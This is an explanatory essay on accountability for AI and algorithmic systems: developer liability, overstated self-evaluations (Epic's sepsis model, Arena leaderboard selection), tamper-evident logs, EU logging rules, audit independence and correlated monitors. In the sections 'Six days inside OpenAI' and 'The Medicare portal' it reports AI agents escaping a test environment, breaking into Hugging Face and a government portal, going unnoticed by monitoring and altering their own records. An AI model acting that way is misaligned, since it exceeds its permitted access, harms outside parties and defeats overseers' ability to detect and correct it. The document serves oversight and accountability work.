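Without privilege, liability can discourage testing. A developer that discovers the 22% error rate and sells the tool anyway has created the best evidence against itself. If it never tests, a claimant must persuade a court that it should have. The temptation not to test is greatest when a fault would be expensive to fix, since a developer that can fix it cheaply can use the test as evidence of care. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for frontier AI, where society depends on developers to discover the risks, and concludes that liability alone is "in certain respects perverse". The article therefore calls for government bodies or neutral outside experts to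 make sure developers investigate.

Liability also has little effect on a company that can't pay. Suppose a developer with $5 million in assets runs a 0.1% risk of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the developer can lose only its $5 million, so its expected loss is $5,000. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer that had to pay more than the developer could would want evidence of safety before it sold a policy. But a policy that covered $50 million would still leave more than 99% of the loss uninsured.

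Even the richest developer couldn't pay for the worst catastrophes, and no payment could compensate the people killed. If a model helped someone start a pandemic that killed a million people, the loss would be $10 trillion at $10 million per life, roughly the figure US agencies use.

Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who favours strict liability, proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If a model caused a smaller harm that showed it could have caused a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. This would give developers a reason to be careful while they could still pay. But it would work only if a smaller accident happened first, the victim could sue, and the court could estimate how close the accident came to being a catastrophe.

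## How reliable developers' own evaluations have been

The case for outside checks is stronger if developers' own tests tend to overstate how well their systems work. This can happen without anyone lying if a developer tests its system on people unlike its eventual users, publishes only the best of many results, trains the system on material close to the test, or sets the pass mark after seeing the scores. There is public evidence of the first three, but outsiders rarely know when a developer chose its pass mark.

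### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems makes patient-record software used in more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Epic reported an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

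Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They found an AUC of only 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, so only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis:

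(2,552 − 1,709) / 6,971 = 843 / 6,971 ≈ 12%

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the gap on Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had treated sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the US government's and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Epic had therefore measured how well the model predicted the cases that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised them, which is less useful to a hospital worried about the cases its doctors miss.

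Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed at least as many cases. The choice of threshold also doesn't explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. Epic also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics promptly. That is a real benefit, but those patients made up only 7% of the sepsis cases.

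Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that independent tests of this first version elsewhere produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so at least one matched the top of Epic's range. A study at another health system, MetroHealth, found that the alerts led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes (Siwicki, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*). Even a fairly inaccurate model can help if its alerts make staff look at some patients sooner.

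### The second version

Epic began work on a replacement for its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results appeared, and released it in 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The new model uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data.

This time the independent results agreed with Epic's. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, including Michigan's.

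| | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan (2021); 0.65–0.84 at four health systems (2026) |
| Second version | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 at four health systems (2026) |

The independent test still followed Epic's advice that hospitals disregard the model's scores during a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. A hospital that read only the AUC wouldn't know that the model gives no reliable warning for these patients.

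A good AUC also doesn't prevent false alarms. At the threshold the researchers used, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals have also been slow to switch from the first version. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it, according to Epic.

### The best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score on a public leaderboard that has great influence in the industry.

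*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests and found that some developers had privately tested several unreleased versions of a model and published only the score of the version they preferred. Before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard and 16 on the image leaderboard. According to the paper's conference abstract, the version that went public after the 27 tests took second place.

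A developer with several candidates has to choose one somehow, and a public vote is a reasonable way to do it. But the winner's score will usually be too high, because the winner is partly the version that had the best luck. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good. Each one's score is its true score plus a random error, and the standard error measures the typical size of that error. A single score exceeds the truth by more than two standard errors only about 2.3% of the time. The chance that at least one of 27 independent scores does so is much higher:

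1 − 0.977²⁷ ≈ 0.47

On average, the best of the 27 scores is about 2.0 standard errors too high. The excess is about 0.6 standard errors for the best of two scores, 1.5 for the best of ten, and 2.2 for the best of 50.

Singh and colleagues showed this kind of luck by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other developers' models could have ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. With that much error, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high.

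LMArena, the company behind the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two copies' scores don't really differ because their margins of error overlap. That is true, but a developer that publishes only the higher score still benefits from luck.

LMArena has a better argument about the size of the effect. The paper's simulations depend on the assumed amount of variation, and it reports two different results: a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 points from 20. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points from 50 versions after 3,000 votes. If luck alone explains that gain, the standard error is about 5 points, and the score of the best of 27 versions would be about 10 points too high. LMArena also points out that the excess shrinks as people cast new votes. If the score combined 3,000 votes from before the release with 3,000 from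 after it, the expected excess would fall by half.

The two sides also disagree about whether the testing was fair. LMArena says it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. The paper discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, still allows private testing of several versions. Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. This is a sensible remedy because a retest on new data doesn't favour the version that was lucky the first time.

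The developer of the hiring tool could benefit from luck in the same way. If it built 27 versions, each with a true error rate of 4%, and tested each on a different set of 500 applicants, the lowest measured rate would probably be a little over 2%, well under a 3% limit. With 10,000 applicants per version, the lowest would probably be about 3.6%, which would fail. An employer therefore needs to know how many applicants were in each test and how many versions the developer tried.

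### Training close to the test

Developers can also raise a score by training the system on examples like those in the test. Singh and colleagues trained several copies of a model on the same amount of data, varying only the share from Chatbot Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions resembling those Arena's users ask. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks.

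The experiment shows that a model's score on one test can double while its other abilities barely improve. LMArena fairly objects that an AI model judges the answers in ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the leaderboard, where humans vote.

Meta's leaderboard entry for Llama 4 raised a similar concern. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the version the public could download so that people could compare the two.

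Epic's first sepsis model had a related fault. It treated antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, but a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so the model's inputs partly revealed the answer. When researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, the model did no better than chance, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The second version did much better. Its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis.

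### Moving the pass mark

If the hiring tool's developer had planned a limit of 3%, seen the 4% result and then raised the limit to 5%, the employer would still have the 4% figure, but the pass would give it no reason to think that anyone had judged 4% good enough on its merits.

A developer can also choose the alert threshold that gives the best results on its own test data, but the same threshold may work badly elsewhere. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version of Epic's sepsis model, Wong, Currey and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, a health system in Georgia. At Emory's threshold, the model would have caught less than 60% of Michigan's cases.

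The simplest protection is for the developer to record its limit, threshold and definition of an error before testing, and to give a dated copy to someone outside the company. This costs almost nothing and reveals no trade secrets to the public.

### Enforcement against false accuracy claims

Pieces Technologies sells software that uses AI to summarise hospital patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, a hallucination being a false statement that the AI makes up. A buyer can't interpret this figure without knowing which errors count as severe and whether the rate is per summary, per sentence or per word. If it is per summary, proving it would take a lot of work. Reviewers who find no errors in *n* summaries can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, so they would need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a single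 severe error:

3 / 300,000 = 1 / 100,000

The Texas Attorney General investigated Pieces and concluded that its accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate". Fox reported in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* that a September 2024 settlement requires Pieces to disclose what the figures mean and how it calculated them, or hire an independent auditor. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The case ended without a trial, so it doesn't establish that the figures were false.

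Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as more than 98% accurate. In *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the model behind the tool had learned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers were submitting marketing content. It also alleged that the tool was right only about 53% of the time on non-academic AI-generated text. Workado settled, and the FTC voted 3–0 to approve an order that bans the company from making accuracy claims about such tools without competent and reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence.

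According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC has since cut back on cases about what AI products can do, but it still pursues companies for false statements about their products' capabilities. This enforcement gives developers a reason to check their figures before advertising them, or to advertise none. It is less effective against results that are accurate but incomplete, such as the hiring tool's 4%, because a regulator would have to show that leaving out the 22% misled employers.

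### Outside tests can err too

Defenders of developer testing can reply that outsiders also make questionable choices and usually know the system less well. Research on Epic's second version gives this argument some support. Tuttle and colleagues tested that version on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals and got two very different results from the same data.

They first used one score per stay: the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, the highest of the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86. They then checked the model's predictions hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each correct one rose from 6 to 24. The first method measures whether the model flags the right patients at some point, while the second is closer to the experience of a doctor deciding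 whether to act on an alert.

The model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version on 198,494 patient visits in Massachusetts without showing its scores to staff. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used.

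Tuttle and colleagues' two results, 0.62 and 0.86, differ by more than Epic's original figures differed from Michigan's. Either result could have been published honestly, the lower by someone who wanted to embarrass Epic and the higher by Epic itself. An independent researcher doesn't have the seller's reason to prefer the higher figure, but may prefer to report a striking failure, and independence doesn't determine which method is right.

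For the second version, though, the independent results that used Sepsis-3 and one score per patient visit or stay were all close to or above Epic's range. This suggests a developer's figure can be reliable when everyone uses the same definition and a similar method.

### A comparison that would settle the question

A fair measure of how often developers overstate their results would start with a random sample of tools, perhaps 50 of those on sale for screening job applicants. One product is too few, and famous failures are a biased sample because researchers are more likely to investigate a widely used or suspicious tool than an ordinary one. Before any outside testing, each developer would hand over its reported error rate, its test data, its definition of an error, and the number of versions it had tried.

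Two outside teams would then independently test every tool on new applicants to the employers that use it, following the developer's definition and threshold. If the developers' error rates averaged 4% and the two teams' averaged 6.0% and 6.2%, the developers' figures would understate the error rate by about two percentage points. If one team found 3% and the other 5%, the more urgent problem would be that nobody could measure the error rate reliably.

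The teams would also repeat each developer's test on the developer's original data. If they got 4% there but 6% on new applicants, the developers would have run their tests properly but used too few applicants or unrepresentative ones, or published the luckiest of several results. The number of versions each developer had tried would help distinguish these explanations. If the teams got 6% even on the original data, the developers would have run the tests incorrectly or misreported the results.

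Finally, the teams would break down the errors by group, including people with career gaps.

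## Whether a developer's logs can serve as evidence

A person who complains about one decision needs the record of that decision, because error rates by group show only how often a tool goes wrong. The developer or the deployer usually holds that record, and it may be the best evidence against them. Its value in a dispute depends on what it covers and who could have changed it.

### What a log must hold

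For the applicant with the fourteen-month gap, a usable log entry would contain her CV as the tool read it, the job description, the employer's cut-off, the exact model version and settings, her score, and the time. If the tool chooses its output partly at random, the entry would also need to include the seed, a starting number that makes the random choices repeatable. Someone also has to keep the old model, because nobody can rerun the decision without it.

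An agent's log needs to include every call the agent made to other software, the response to each call, and the agent's permissions at the time. A mistake at step 12 may not cause damage until step 200, and a record of only the agent's final message would show neither the mistake nor the damage.

Logs of this kind can still miss what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confused roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which a record of inputs, outputs and errors doesn't capture. Suppose a recruiter must approve each rejection and approves 300 in ten minutes, or one every two seconds. An entry reading "human review: yes" wouldn't show how fast the recruiter worked, so the log would need to record the time of every approval.

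A fuller log also holds more personal data. CVs contain addresses, employment histories and sometimes hints of illness, so a company that keeps them for years creates a privacy risk for every applicant to help the few who complain. Restricting access and setting a deletion date would reduce the risk, but the date has to be late enough for people to bring a claim.

### Making changes visible

Information that nobody recorded usually cannot be recovered. Routine deletion may remove recorded information after a month, and this can later be hard to tell from deliberate destruction. A log may also cover only part of an agent's work, or someone may alter it.

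Append-only storage lets software add log entries but not edit or remove them. This prevents many accidental edits and deletions, but an administrator can often switch the restriction off or replace the whole store.

A hash chain makes alterations visible. A hash function turns any record into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character of the record produces a completely different fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

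hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone changes entry 40 in a log of 1,000, the fingerprints of that entry and the 960 after it will no longer match. But a developer that holds the whole log can recompute all 961 almost instantly and present a consistent chain. To prevent this, the developer has to give the latest fingerprint to an outsider regularly, say every midnight. It then can't rewrite an earlier day's entries without creating a mismatch with the fingerprints the outsider holds. The outsider doesn't need to see any of the entries and needs little storage, since a common type of fingerprint takes up 32 bytes and ten years of daily ones would fit in about 117 kilobytes.

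A fingerprint can prove that a log has changed, but recovering the original requires an outside custodian to hold a full copy. This costs more and creates another place from which personal data could leak.

Even an unaltered log may be incomplete. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) describe a company that recorded the contents of 3,413 public addresses but had to exclude 82 because its tool might have read only part of the content. In 74 of those cases, the tool had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A digital fingerprint of a partial recording is still valid, because it shows only that the recorded part has not been altered. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the recording finished, what population it came from, and what was left out and why.

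### The EU's logging duties

The EU AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems, including hiring tools. Under *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use.

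Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list doesn't require the system to keep the image when it fails to recognise someone. There is no such list for hiring tools, so a developer might argue that logging a score and a time is enough, and an applicant's lawyer would have to argue that nobody can trace a decision from those.

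Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires providers to keep logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* places a similar duty on deployers, but only for logs under their control. The IAPP gives the same six-month minimum for deployers and lists proof of log retention among the gaps in deployers' evidence.

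If the hiring tool runs on the developer's servers, the employer may not control any logs and so may have none to keep. It would then depend on the developer for the records it needs to answer a complaint, unless the contract gave it a copy.

Keeping logs for six months would be long enough for an applicant who complains after six weeks, but it may be too short for a lawsuit. Under the EU's new product liability rules, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A court can only order a defendant to disclose evidence that the defendant still has. A longer period may be "appropriate" for a system that can cause such injuries, but the provider is the first to decide whether it is.

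Article 12 also doesn't require tamper-evident logs, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out. A developer could comply by keeping logs in a file that its own staff can edit. The logging duties take effect at the same time as the Act's other high-risk requirements, in December 2027 at the earliest.

Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* describes a draft international standard for AI logging that covers common capabilities, requirements and a way of organising the logged information. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that a European companion, prEN 18229-1, was at the stage where national bodies comment. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives a planned European publication date of 14 June 2027, which would leave developers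 less than six months before the first duties apply.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The Horizon scandal shows how much harm courts can do when they trust a supplier's records. From 1999, the Post Office kept its branch accounts on Horizon, a system that Fujitsu supplied and maintained. When a branch held less cash than Horizon recorded, the Post Office blamed the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. Over the next 16 years, courts across the UK convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that involved Horizon.

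Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999 after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that it served no useful purpose. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster who wanted to challenge the Post Office's Horizon computer system needed evidence of its faults, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

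In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra of stealing about £74,000 from her branch, and she went to prison while pregnant. Her lawyers had asked several times for more information about Horizon, and a Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution.

The High Court found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

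Horizon was ordinary accounting software, but a presumption that computers work would cause the same problem for someone challenging an AI system's log. In Horizon's case, a hash chain with its fingerprints held by an outside party could have exposed remote changes to old entries. But when a bug recorded the wrong amount in the first place, the chain would have preserved that wrong amount.

The current reform began in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how criminal courts should treat records that software generates. It wanted to leave out routine material such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings, since proving the reliability of every device would slow down thousands of simple cases. *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (Marshall, Christie and colleagues, 2021) had proposed a compromise in which the party relying on the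 computer would first disclose its known bugs, security standards and records of changes. That party would then have to prove that the evidence was sound only if these records revealed a problem that might have affected it. The first step would be easy for an AI developer that already kept such records, but one that didn't would have trouble persuading a court to trust its logs.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

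A developer may also fail to produce a log that would help the other side. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using the Autopilot driver-assistance system went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped.

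Soon after the crash, the car sent Tesla a package of video and sensor data, and the car's computer then marked the local copy for deletion. The plaintiffs wanted the data to show what Autopilot had detected, but Tesla said for years that it didn't have it. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a hacker working for the plaintiffs had recovered the data from the car's computer, and that Tesla later found its copy on its servers. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding evidence. Tesla denied this, and one of its lawyers told the newspaper that the company had been clumsy.

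That month a federal jury held Tesla 33% responsible for the crash, which made its share of the $129 million in compensation about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict was about Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings, so it doesn't establish that the company hid the data deliberately.

The only reason the plaintiffs could prove that the data existed was that some of it had survived in a computer Tesla didn't control. A job applicant has nowhere else to look if the hiring tool runs entirely on the developer's servers and the developer reports that it can't find her record.

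### *Raine v. OpenAI*

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT for months. Their case relies partly on OpenAI's own monitoring records. They allege in the complaint that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, but that no safeguard ever ended the conversations.

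OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that the complaint quotes selectively from his chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

If the alleged figures are right, they could help show what OpenAI's system had detected and when. They wouldn't show by themselves that any employee knew. Some of the low-confidence flags may also have been false alarms, and a court would need to know how often the system flagged harmless messages from other users. So the log would need to include whether the system changed its behaviour after each flag, whether it sent the case to a person, and what that person decided.

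The full transcripts matter to both sides, and neither should be able to choose which part of the log the court sees. A few alarming messages may give a false impression of what months of conversation were like, and so may a count of how often the chatbot recommended a helpline.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Outside investigators also need access to the developer's records. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the staff running the test. OpenAI didn't learn of the breach until about a week later, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and counted roughly 17,600 automated actions on its systems, according to The Decoder's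 *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI couldn't edit those records, but it held the transcripts of what its agents had been doing and why.

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike, among others, to validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published their report in August and disclosed its terms:

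- They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, spread over three visits.
- They took no fee but accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models, and they used about $400,000 worth.
- OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. Earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms.

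The researchers' visit was originally planned for two days. OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer their questions and then to supply a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. This improved the report, and the researchers praised the company's openness. But they could return only when invited, whereas an embedded assessor would have had continuing access.

The date limit excluded some relevant events, since OpenAI's staff had noticed agents behaving unexpectedly as early as May. Even within the period covered, the data lacked a small fraction of the agents' activity. The agents had also altered some of the records.

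The three researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to examine, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The $400,000 in credits paid for this analysis. None of it was personal income, but without it the researchers would have had to find the money elsewhere or read far less. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reported that one of the agents they used had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios that the researchers didn't believe it had deceived them but couldn't confirm this.

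OpenAI had the right to redact the public report. Wijk and colleagues quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report, and OpenAI allowed thirty of them in the public one. The researchers paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They also stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't check that statement, but they can hold the researchers to it. The researchers also acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

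According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run all the models involved in a serious incident, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. An investigator with only the transcripts can describe what the agents did, but may not be able to find out which part of their training led to it.

### The Medicare portal

In another case, OpenAI had the records for almost two months before it documented the incident they contained. The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) comes from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review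 of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed the agency responsible, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email about 36 hours later.

OpenAI took 54 days to find and document the breach and another 29 to report it, or 83 days in all. If the agency had kept its server logs for only 60 days, it would have deleted its own record of the break-in more than three weeks before the email arrived.

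A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of documenting the incident, the agency would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Shortening the first 54 days of the delay would require monitoring that detects such behaviour as it happens.

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the Australian government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing from the company on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government. OpenAI has since introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such incidents.

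### Grading an audit's independence

An auditor with no ties to a developer may still depend on the developer's records, or use an AI model with the same blind spots as the one under audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore propose grading every audit of an AI agent on three scales. The "principal" scale measures who controls the auditor. The "substrate" scale measures how much the auditor's AI and the audited system depend on the same technical parts, such as models, tools and hosting. The "evidence" scale measures who could alter the records without detection.

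| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records, with fingerprints held outside |
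| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, or exact checks that anyone can repeat | As grade 2, plus proof of which code produced the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because an adversary needs only one weak point. An auditor appointed by a regulator would get 0 if it used the audited company's model and relied on the agent's own reports. If a company won't disclose which model and tools it uses, the substrate grade can't exceed 1. A named person must sign the audit opinion, even if AI did much of the work.

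On these scales, the Hugging Face investigation would probably get about 2 for principal, because the researchers came from separate organisations but had no enforceable right of access. It would get at most 1 for evidence because OpenAI controlled the transcripts. Any finding that rested only on the work of the model involved in the attack would get 0 for substrate and therefore 0 overall. A researcher who rechecked that finding by hand would raise its substrate grade.

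The substrate scale reflects the fact that two checkers with the same blind spots are worth little more than one. Suppose checker A misses a fault with probability pA and checker B with probability pB. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0 if the misses are unrelated. The chance that both miss the fault is:

P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

The first term is the chance that two unrelated checkers both miss. The second adds the misses they share. If each checker misses 10% of faults and the misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both:

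0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 5.5%:

0.01 + 0.5 × √(0.09 × 0.09) = 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055

Out of 1,000 faults, the first checker misses 100. A second checker catches 90 of those if its misses are unrelated to the first's, but only 45 if they are correlated. At a correlation of 1, it catches none.

Adding more checkers of the same kind doesn't help much either. With *n* equally correlated checkers, the number of independent opinions is roughly *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), which can never exceed two if ρ is 0.5. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried only about two independent votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44:

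9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) ≈ 2

Those judges were rating text, so the correlation between AI auditors may be quite different. Still, the result suggests that buying models from several vendors gives less independence than one would expect from the number of vendors.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also modeled how different audits would perform. An outside firm using the audited system's model family would find and report 8.9% of the hardest type of fault, even with tamper-evident records. An internal team with a different model and the best evidence would find and report 51.6%. These figures depend on assumed values, such as an internal team reporting 60% of the faults it finds, and nobody has tested them on real audits.

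The same calculations show a weakness in the overall grade. The internal team gets only 1 because of its reporting line, while an audit with 2 on every scale gets 2 but finds just 45.8% of the hardest faults. A buyer should therefore ask for all three grades. The evidence grade is often the easiest to improve, since going from 1 to 2 mainly takes signed entries and regular fingerprints held by someone else. Going from 2 to 3 on the principal scale requires someone other than the audited company to appoint and pay the auditor.

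## Whether auditors stay independent when the audited company pays them

Under the Illinois act, California's SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act, developers hire their own auditors or verifiers, so none of these audits would earn the top grade on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of who controls the auditor. The Illinois act and SB 813 ban fees that depend on the result, so a company can't pay extra for a pass, but it can still hire a different auditor or verifier the next year.

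### How leniency arises without fraud

Suppose an audit firm earns a profit of $300,000 a year from a developer that has a 90% chance of renewing the contract each year. On average, the firm can expect nine more years of work:

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9

Now suppose a damaging report would cut the chance of the next renewal to 50%. The firm could then expect only five more years:

0.5 × (1 + 9) = 5

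An honest report would therefore cost the firm four years' profit, or $1.2 million, even though nobody has offered a bribe and this year's fee is the same either way. The auditor can protect that money without lying. If she finds the hiring tool's 22% error rate for people with career gaps, she could defend calling it either a serious failing or something for management to look into, and the milder wording is much better for her firm.

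An auditor that also sells consulting to the company has more to lose by displeasing it, because the company can end both contracts. The auditor may also have to audit systems that its own colleagues helped design.

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. If the evaluator's research and reputation rely on seeing unreleased models, the developer can hurt it by not inviting it back. A developer may also get a favorable result from a strict auditor by limiting the audit to a narrow measure, such as a hiring tool's overall error rate.

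Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite research on financial auditing that found that being paid by the audited company systematically shifted auditors' findings in management's favour. They consider AI assessors especially exposed to this pressure because many are small.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The best-known example comes from financial auditing. Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using a network of partnerships to hide debts and losses. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved its accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services.

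Andersen's partners knew that Enron was a risky client, and they met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep it. An email about the meeting recorded that the fees might reach $100 million a year. Andersen kept Enron as a client, and in March, after Enron complained, the firm removed Carl Bass from Enron matters. Bass was an internal specialist who had objected to some of Enron's accounting.

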